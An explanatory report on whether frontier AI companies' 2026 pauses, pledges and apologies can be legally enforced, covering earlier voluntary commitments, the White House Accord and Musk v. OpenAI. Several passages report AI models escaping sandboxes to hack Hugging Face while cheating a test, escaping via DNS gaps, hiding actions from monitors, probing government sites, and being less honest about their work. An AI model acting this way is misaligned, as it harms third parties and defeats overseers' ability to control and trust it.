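# Are AI companies' promises to slow down, and their apologies, enforceable? How frontier developers can be held to account

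## What the AI companies promised, and what makes a promise enforceable

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In the second half of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development, and both companies paused some of their training or testing. They did so after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) had broken into other organisations' computers. Most of the promises the companies made in those months were voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law required them to make. Such a promise is enforceable only if someone other than the company can detect a breach and obtain an order, a payment or a penalty for it. Contract law, consumer protection, safety statutes, liability and company law are different ways to attempt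 this, and all of them start from what the company said and did.

### July to November 2026

In July, OpenAI internally tested several models' hacking skills inside a sandbox, a computing environment they were not supposed to be able to leave. The models escaped and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). They were trying to cheat on the test, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. The company later called it a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

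OpenAI described what it had stopped in a post of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the incident, it halted inference (running a model rather than training it) in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then restored workloads one at a time. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, training in which a model earns rewards for passing tests, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold, while smaller-scale training continued.

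OpenAI paused its largest training run until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026). There, the company wrote that it had paused "certain frontier training". Retellings tended to drop the word "certain". The summary above Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), for example, describes a pause in "frontier training efforts". Anyone who wants to hold a company to a pause has to start with the narrower wording.

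A different rule, in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, slowed work on Astra, the model the company was preparing at the time. The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's safety framework, a published document in which a developer lists the risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. Its top level for hacking ability is "Critical". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. It released the model that month.

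Anthropic's pauses were narrower, as far as is publicly known. The company delayed one stage of pretraining (the initial phase, in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data) to strengthen security. It also suspended some tests that gave its models internet access. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported both measures on 24 November.

The year's best-known statement was "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. He wrote that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities, but that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", as quoted by Freedom Bunker. It is therefore accurate to say that he promised to slow down, but not that he promised to stop. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with him,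 and both companies pledged to admit embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a developer with access to its models, records and staff.

OpenAI paused training again eight days after the essay. On 20 September one of its research models found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to get out of a restricted training environment and query a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to this escape, and that the company's kill switch had failed.

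Other coverage gave a different cause for the pause. OpenAI announced the pause on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. In one case they found developer keys at the Department of Education, and in another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The Associated Press story, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, reported the two announcements together. The dates fit the DNS escape better. OpenAI later said that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause began on 20 September, five days before OpenAI announced it.

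OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, when it restarted reinforcement learning and internal inference on its frontier models, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported. The public learned of it on 23 October from OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

OpenAI itself decided to restart training. Before doing so, it had teams of its own agents attack the training environment, and they escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company patched the weaknesses they found and cut the models off from the internet. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from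 the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Neither that report nor The Tribune's mentions any outside approval of the restart.

During the September pause, OpenAI also dropped the planned release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model does what people want. It was less honest about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the decision was separate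 from the paused models, and Altman attributed it to the normal course of business. By 18 November, according to Exame, OpenAI was describing the decision as a postponement that gave it more time to meet its safety criteria. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use the day before.

Nothing close to a general halt was in force at the end of November. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who feared that the ability to control models was falling behind the models' capabilities. Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future models in-house or to stop training new ones. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. That is a fair point, and it is also a reason to ask whether any "pause" covers training, testing, internal use or release.

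### Apology, pause, promise, pledge, duty

News reports have used "commitment" for at least five different acts, and the law treats them very differently.

A company that apologizes, as one did to Australia in 2026, may admit facts that matter in a later lawsuit, but the apology does not by itself bind the company to do anything in the future.

A unilateral pause is conduct rather than a promise, so the company can normally end it whenever it chooses. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning was over by the time it told the public, so nobody had relied on a promise that the pause would happen or last. Similarly, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and it owed nobody an explanation when it released its next product.

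A conditional promise commits a company in advance to stop if X happens, or not to restart until Y. The Preparedness Framework contains many such promises, and the Astra episode is the best evidence that they can affect what a company does, since OpenAI slowed the work in August because of a rule it had published earlier. The trigger was fairly precise. A model counts as Critical if, for instance, it can find and build working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. The weakness was in the condition for going ahead, which was that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, because OpenAI decided what was sufficient.

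Some of OpenAI's internal rules are stricter. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a rule that staff must pause a training run immediately if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, but OpenAI's own wording is that teams are "expected to" pause it.

Two or more companies make a joint pledge when they commit to the same thing together or in answer to each other. The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 is an example. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "common limits" across the industry, with progress beyond them dependent on how well developers understand their models. Altman endorsed the proposal, but it is not yet a joint pledge because, as Exame points out, it does not commit the companies to stop. The advantage of a joint pledge is that no signatory has to slow down alone.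 However, it gives signatories no claim against each other unless they draft it as a contract.

Only a legal duty binds a company that no longer agrees to it. Such a duty can come from a statute, a contract or a court order. California's lawsuit over the July intrusion and Florida's request for a halt to ChatGPT's development both seek such an order, and both were still undecided in the latest reports. The federal government has shown little interest in imposing a duty. After OpenAI's September announcement, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

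### Five questions to ask of any promise

The acts overlap, and a conditional promise can become a legal duty if a statute or contract incorporates it. Asking the same five questions of each undertaking is more useful than arguing about its label.

1. **Is the content definite?** A judge has to be able to set the words beside the conduct and see whether they match. "We will not train this model before 1 March" passes. OpenAI's statement in *Path to Astra* that the field needs "a willingness to slow down" does not. Lawyers call a boast too vague to count as a factual claim puffery, and courts generally refuse to punish it.

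2. **Can an outsider see a breach?** A training run takes place on private computers, and from outside a paused cluster may look much like a busy one. The records do exist. In November OpenAI described a system named Control Room that gives every research task an identifier, makes the model's engine request permission before it produces output, and can stop a task within 35 seconds; The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* summarised it. A log of that kind could show an inspector exactly when a pause began and ended, but only if the inspector had a right to read it.

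3. **Who has standing?** Standing is the legal right of a particular person or body to bring a claim. A party to a contract has it, and so as a rule does someone whom a breach has injured. A worried member of the public usually does not. Public officials can sometimes fill the gap. In the United States the Federal Trade Commission and the state attorneys general enforce deception law, the consumer-protection rules against misleading business statements. An attorney general can also sue over a public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the safety or rights of a whole community.

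4. **What sanction follows?** A court may award damages, impose a civil penalty or order a company to give up profits. For a broken pause the most useful remedy is an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, because disobedience is contempt of court and brings penalties of its own. Where the only cost is bad press, the promise has a price but no legal sanction.

5. **Can the promisor withdraw?** A company can edit a web page in an afternoon. In August, with Astra close to the framework's highest threshold, OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. There were respectable reasons for that, since most of the text dated from 2023 and models had outgrown it. The company was still free to change the rule while the rule was constraining it. At the other end of the scale stands a consent decree, a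 settlement that a court enters as its own order and that a company cannot drop without the court's leave.

To be enforceable, a promise needs a good answer to all five questions. Even a precise, easily monitored promise is unenforceable if nobody has standing to sue over it, and a heavy fine does little good if no outsider can tell when the company has broken its promise.

### "Only when we are confident"

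OpenAI's September statement is a good test case for the questions because it sounds like a firm condition. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place.

One condition of the promise, "additional safeguards", is a question of fact, but a single new filter would satisfy it. The other, that OpenAI be "confident", matters more and describes the company's state of mind. OpenAI alone judges whether that condition is met, and it could break the promise only by restarting while it privately lacked the confidence it claimed. A claimant would need internal messages or a witness to prove that.

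Nobody outside the company could have noticed the restart either. Training was running again by 10 October, but the company did not confirm this until 23 October. METR and Redwood Research had seen more than most outsiders, but their role was to report weaknesses, and they had no power to delay the restart.

OpenAI addressed the statement to the public, so it is hard to identify anyone who could sue over it under ordinary contract law. An attorney general could try a deception claim if the statement proved false when made, but that claim would not establish that OpenAI owed anyone a longer pause. OpenAI faced no legal penalty for restarting early because nobody could legally require it to keep the promise.

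OpenAI seems to have kept its word, which is decent evidence of good faith. The pause happened, the attack exercise found real flaws, and the company says its security work over the summer was very burdensome and delayed its research. But an honest promise can still be unenforceable. Almost all of the evidence is OpenAI's own account of its own systems, and the decision is set to stay in-house. Under the training guidelines that OpenAI published at the end of September, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve each run. The company hopes to develop these approvals into safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular run or release is acceptably safe. Mowshowitz in thezvi welcomed the plan and said he would ideally add the board and members of the technical staff to the list of approvers, which would give more people a veto but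 keep it inside the company.

OpenAI's promise expired once the company declared itself confident and restarted on 1 October, so it did not need to withdraw it. OpenAI has said that it expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge, but it has not committed to what would trigger the next pause or who would decide when it ends.

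## How earlier voluntary commitments were kept

Frontier developers made public safety promises well before the summer of 2026, and some are now old enough to check. The largest set dates from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

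The companies said they would attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also said they would label AI-generated pictures and sound, report publicly on each model's abilities and limits, study risks to society, and use AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and nobody was responsible for checking that the companies kept them. They were to last until regulation on the same issues came into force.

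### What the 2023 scorecard found

The fullest check came two years later in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the wording of the text the companies had signed. For the commitment on model weights, three indicators cover whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff whose jobs require it.

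A company earned a point if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to vague commitments, which did not specify how much red-teaming or protection of children would be enough.

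The 16 companies scored 52% on average in the published version of the paper and 53% in the first version. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero. One table in the paper gives Palantir all three points on weights, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero, but the published abstract gives 17% and 11. The companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

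A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required a company to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without saying so publicly. Companies have the best excuse for silence about how they protect model weights, since a detailed description of their defences would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that at least one company met each indicator, so some disclosure must be possible. The 17% is therefore best read as the share of the promised security that an outsider could confirm, and actual security may have been much better.

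The scores can also overstate how well a company kept its commitments. The average for labelling AI-generated media was 92%, but most signatories made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. The seven that did make them averaged 84%. The researchers also gave credit for good steps without deducting anything for conduct that worked against a commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

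The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to sell them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the largest developers, averaged 74%, against 39% for the other ten. The members may have taken the commitments more seriously, but it may equally be that the commitments described things large developers already did and made little sense for a company that hardly trains models.

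An earlier, less formal check had similar results. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, who thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. OpenAI's reward scheme for reporting flaws excluded problems with the models themselves. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether a model could copy itself, although the commitments specifically mention this. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

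Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for its reward scheme. OpenAI may have improved the scheme in the months after Stein-Perlman's assessment, or the researchers may have interpreted the promise less strictly than he did. Both verdicts are defensible because there is no agreed standard for judging whether the promise was kept.

Two newer scorecards are useful for judging how open or careful AI companies are in general, but they don't cover whether companies kept their 2023 commitments. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what developers disclose about their models, put the average at about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although its indicators had changed. In the December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that favours stricter rules, gave no company more than a C+.

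### Seoul, the 20% pledge and Anthropic's pause

Individual promises show more than averages do, because the wording and the outcome can stand side by side.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Some had already signed the White House commitments, but the new signatories included companies from outside the United States, such as Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung and Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to state in it what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

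Anyone could check the promise to publish a framework, because it had a deadline and a visible product. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, ten of them among the original 16. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and said a revised version would follow within three months. It missed that deadline, which critics noticed at once, and published the finished framework in August 2025. The promise not to develop a model is much harder to check, because each company writes its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

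OpenAI's best-known broken promise dates from July 2023, when it set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. (Compute means processing power, the scarcest resource in AI research.) In May 2024 Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Soon afterwards the journalist Jeremy Kahn, citing people familiar with the team's work, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

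OpenAI's pledge of compute for safety research was less precise than it looked. It was based on the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that became a smaller share of the total as the company grew. The pledge's four-year period runs to July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time. In a letter to US senators in the summer of 2024, the company said the pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company, not just one team. That is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which tied the compute to one research problem. OpenAI never published a running total, so nobody outside the company can tell how much compute safety research received under either reading.

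Anthropic openly withdrew its promise to pause. In September 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. This was the firmest pause pledge any large developer had made. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Anthropic would now hold back for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

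Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. It also said that the science of testing models had proved less conclusive than it had hoped, and that one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. It replaced the pledge with more disclosure, through published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, and separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do.

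Critics accepted some of this but were still alarmed. Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine that the change was evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models, and that society was not prepared for what might follow. Two years earlier, he had warned in Transformer's article that voluntary testing would not be enough forever and that the industry would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". Other critics objected that a pledge to stop is only worth having if the company keeps it when stopping becomes expensive.

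The second objection is stronger. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and it could have argued then that pausing alone helps the least careful developer. The main change since then seems to be how much Anthropic would give up by keeping its promise. Its reasoning may still be right as policy, but it implies that any developer's promise to pause alone is worth little in a close race. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had already provided for this situation by allowing the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

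### Promises that companies kept

Anthropic did keep another conditional promise in its framework, to apply stricter security and misuse protections once a model might give real help to someone making chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 the company applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model was that dangerous, though it had not established that it was. The protections cost money and sometimes blocked harmless requests. However, just over a week before applying them, Anthropic had made the promise easier to keep by narrowing the security standard so that it no longer covered the most sophisticated insiders.

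OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026, a second example of a company following its own published rule despite some disadvantage to itself. The other pauses that year were expensive and voluntary, but they did not fulfil an earlier promise. They show that companies sometimes stop for their own reasons, but they are weak evidence of whether a company will stop because it promised to.

Companies did better still on promises that demanded less of them. OpenAI and Anthropic gave a government body access to their models, and both received full marks for red-teaming in the study by Wang and colleagues. Anthropic also keeps a web page that lists each of its commitments and what it has done about it, a practice the researchers recommend to the rest of the industry.

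### What goes with keeping a promise

Whether companies kept a promise seems to have depended most on how much they had to give up. They kept promises that helped sales or needed only a few staff, and did worse on those that took scarce resources away from building models, such as the pledge of 20% of compute. Competition makes such sacrifices harder. Anthropic gave it as a reason for dropping the pause pledge, and OpenAI wrote it into its framework as grounds for an exception. The 2026 pauses are a partial counterexample, since they required sacrifices in the middle of a race. But OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's servers, so continuing would also have had downsides.

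A vague promise is easy to keep on paper because almost any step will satisfy it. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company just behind the leaders could have had no obligations. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best. A precise promise makes failure easier to spot, which can create some pressure, as xAI's late framework suggests. But promising a percentage doesn't add precision unless people have agreed what it is a percentage of.

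Visibility probably helps too, but the scorecard cannot prove it, because a study that counts only public evidence will always find that visible promises did better. The safest claim is that outsiders could point out xAI's missed date within days, while the public learned about OpenAI's compute only through a resignation and anonymous sources.

These conclusions rest on a handful of cases, which people remember because something went wrong or because a company publicised what went right. Nobody has counted the promises that companies quietly kept or dropped. The features also tend to occur together, since costly promises are often the ones that competition threatens and that companies prefer not to discuss. OpenAI came top of the scorecard but also made the 20% pledge, so its good record on many small commitments was a poor guide to what it would do about an expensive one.

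### The White House Accord

The newest joint pledge repeats much of the design of the 2023 commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, one page of commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia). Trump called the agreement morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

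The companies agreed to four layers of control, but the Accord as signed set no deadline for any of them. The first dates came on 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies, with SpaceX attending for xAI. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported the dates, citing a White House statement.

| Layer | What each company agreed to | Target date set on 3 December |
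|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure models do not hack into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
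| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord is better than the 2023 commitments because it sets dates and its layers are things a company either has or lacks, which is easier to judge than whether a company "empowers" its safety staff. It also covers models during training, which matters because the 2026 break-ins happened in testing, before release.

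But the Accord has familiar gaps. The National Law Review pointed out that it creates no legal requirement, imposes no penalty and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. A company may choose and pay its own auditor, with no rules on who counts as independent or what the auditor must test. Nobody has to publish the audit reports. The board committee must oversee repairs, but the Accord contains no promise to pause anything and does not specify what the committee should do when an auditor finds something serious, such as whether to stop a training run.

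Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the companies must hire an auditor by the end of the year but have no deadline for completing any audit. He also reports that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the internal controls are meant to cover, and that contact between the government and the companies will now run through the Frontier Model Forum. This arrangement is convenient for both sides, but it puts an industry body between the government and each company that made the promise.

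Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments say exactly what counts as fulfilling them, fit each company's business, and be verifiable by the public. The Accord's four layers make it a little clearer what counts as fulfilment. But the Accord isn't tailored to each company, since Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, signed the same text as OpenAI. It is also arguably harder for the public to verify than the 2023 commitments, in which companies at least promised to publish reports on their models.

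Another voluntary scheme from 2026 is even less transparent. After Trump ordered officials in June to set up government reviews of frontier models, the administration and the companies agreed a framework that the government does not plan to publish. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the public and much of the industry do not know which models it covers, what the thresholds are or which "trusted partners" get early access. The tests that decide whether a model falls under the scheme may be classified. There are good security reasons to keep some tests secret, but if a company broke its word, only the company and the government might ever know.

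The Accord states that it may make sense "over time" to turn its four layers into law, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) distinguishes from supporting such a law now. The law firm also sees a legal risk in the companies' agreement to meet regularly and set standards, because plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. A federal task force announced on 4 October, whose leaders include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

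As of 4 December, none of the dates in the timetable the signatories had agreed to had arrived. The first is 31 December, by which each of the six should have an outside auditor under contract. If a company announces its auditor's name and what the auditor may examine, outsiders will have something to check, but the Accord does not require it to announce either.

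## Public promises and apologies in contract and evidence law

In most cases, nobody could sue a frontier developer for breach of contract if it broke its word to slow down. Contract law enforces exchanges between particular people, but the companies addressed their calls for slower progress to everyone and asked for nothing in return. The legal question about apologies is when a claimant can use them as evidence.

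### Why a promise to the world is usually not a contract

In the United States, contract law is mostly state law made by judges, but the basic requirements vary little between states. One party must make an offer, which is a proposed exchange, and another must accept it. Each side must give consideration, meaning something of value that it hands over, does or gives up in return for the other's promise. The terms must be definite, and there must be an identifiable promisee, the person who received the promise and can sue on it.

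A promise to the public can occasionally pass these tests. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, an English case of 1893, a manufacturer advertised £100 for anyone who used its remedy as directed and still caught influenza. Mrs Carlill did so, and the court made the company pay. The company had asked for a specific act, and she accepted the offer and gave consideration by performing it. AI companies make this kind of offer when they advertise rewards for reporting security flaws. A researcher who reports a flaw under the published terms has a decent claim to the money.

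A company that promises to develop AI more slowly asks nobody to do anything in return. It may lose revenue by keeping the promise, but a loss to the party making a promise is not consideration. Public goodwill doesn't count either, unless someone gave it in exchange for the promise. Without a bargain, the company has only announced a plan, which it can change.

American courts recognise two main ways round this. Promissory estoppel protects a person who reasonably relied on a promise, even though she gave nothing in return. She must show that the promise was clear, that the company should have expected her to rely on it, and that relying on it caused her a loss. Courts can limit the remedy to what fairness requires, which often means repaying what she spent.

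A third-party beneficiary claim lets an outsider enforce a contract between two other parties if they meant the contract to benefit her. It isn't enough that she would have been better off if they had kept it. Because almost every government contract benefits the public in some way, courts presume that ordinary citizens cannot sue to enforce one. That presumption would probably defeat a private citizen who tried to enforce OpenAI's agreement with California over the company's restructuring.

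### Altman's call for slower progress

Altman voiced support for "pacing" on Sunday 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He wrote that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid. But he said progress should be slower than it could be, because evaluations, monitoring and safety cases take time and resources, as Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* reported.

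It is hard to find an offer here. The closest is an exchange between the two chief executives, in which Amodei proposed that developers slow down and Altman agreed. But neither offered his own company's restraint in exchange for the other's. Altman said that companies should not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. If OpenAI meant to slow down whatever its rivals did, they had nothing to accept and gave no consideration.

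The terms are also indefinite. "Slower than it could be" compares OpenAI's pace with the pace it could have kept, which only OpenAI can estimate, and a single extra week of testing would satisfy it. The most definite part of the statement was that OpenAI now writes safety cases before reinforcement-learning runs that it expects to improve a model's capabilities substantially. That describes a current practice, so OpenAI could drop it next year without breaking a contract. If the description was untrue, the obvious claim would be deception.

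There is also no particular promisee. Altman argued that the public deserves confidence in American AI companies, and the public cannot sue as a body over a contract.

Promissory estoppel looks more hopeful because it needs no bargain, but somebody must have relied on the statement. Several people might say that they did:

- A business might have put off spending on cyber defence because it expected dangerous models to arrive later, and then suffered an attack. It would have a real loss, but a judge would ask why it relied on a statement that also said progress would stay rapid.
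- A rival might have delayed its own model in the belief that OpenAI would do the same. Its loss could be enormous. Anthropic did delay its next model, but for reasons of its own, so Altman's words were not the cause.
- An employee might have turned down another job because she wanted to work at a company that was slowing down. Altman had told a companywide meeting shortly before that OpenAI was open to this, according to The News International's *Sam Altman says OpenAI open to slower AI development amid safety scrutiny* (2026). She could at least name an audience and put a figure on the lost pay. But being open to something is a long way from promising it.

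The employee probably has the strongest of these claims, but it is still weak. If she won, a court would be much more likely to award her money than to order OpenAI to train its models more slowly. Members of the public who fear faster AI have a harder case because they have not lost anything by relying on the statement. The danger they worry about would be the same if they had never read it. A third-party beneficiary claim fails at an earlier step, because there is no underlying contract.

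Better drafting would solve only part of this. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (reported in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). A court can measure a 14-day wait, and internal records should show when the company first used a model for this purpose. The promise is far more definite than Altman's, but Anthropic made it to nobody in particular and received nothing for it.

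### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who made the main attempt to hold an AI company to its founding promises, had most of the ties to the company that the public lacks. He co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million in its early years and corresponded directly with the people he accused of breaking their word. He said they had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and then turned it into a business to enrich themselves. OpenAI replied that his donations came with no such commitment and that he had himself pushed for a for-profit company.

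Musk began by suing for breach of contract in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). His express contract claim never reached trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed it in May 2025 because no single document set out a contract, and she did not accept that emails written between 2015 and 2019 amounted to one. She did let him argue that the parties' conduct showed an implied contract, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025). This was a limited success, because at that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true.

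Contract then faded from the case. The four claims that OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reject before trial that October rested on other ideas:

- Breach of charitable trust means that someone accepted a gift for a particular charitable purpose and used it for something else.
- Fraud, in this case, meant making a promise with no intention of keeping it.
- Constructive fraud covers misleading conduct by someone who owes the victim a special duty, even without proof of an intent to deceive.
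- Unjust enrichment means keeping a benefit that it would be unfair to keep.

All of these depended on Musk's money or on his relationship with the founders. In March 2025 the judge called it "a toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust and refused to block OpenAI's restructuring on that basis, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* sent the claims against OpenAI to trial.

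The same ruling shows how much a claimant's own dealings with a company matter. Musk had also accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, of enriching itself at his expense. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that the judge rejected this claim because Musk needed at least a "quasi-contractual" relationship with Microsoft. But she let him argue that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties to donors. Someone who has only read a safety pledge online has less of a relationship with the company than Musk had with Microsoft.

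The trial lasted three weeks. Musk wanted OpenAI to pay its nonprofit arm more than $130 billion ($150 billion in some reports). He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and undo the restructuring. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, nine jurors found unanimously that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding at once. She said there was substantial evidence for it and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

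California gives a claimant three years to sue over a charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, so he could not recover for harm before August 2021 on the trust claim or before August 2022 on the unjust enrichment claim. He testified that he had waited because he believed Altman's reassurances, and that only Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 convinced him that the charity had been "stolen". According to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, OpenAI's lawyers said he had known about the for-profit plans since at least 2017.

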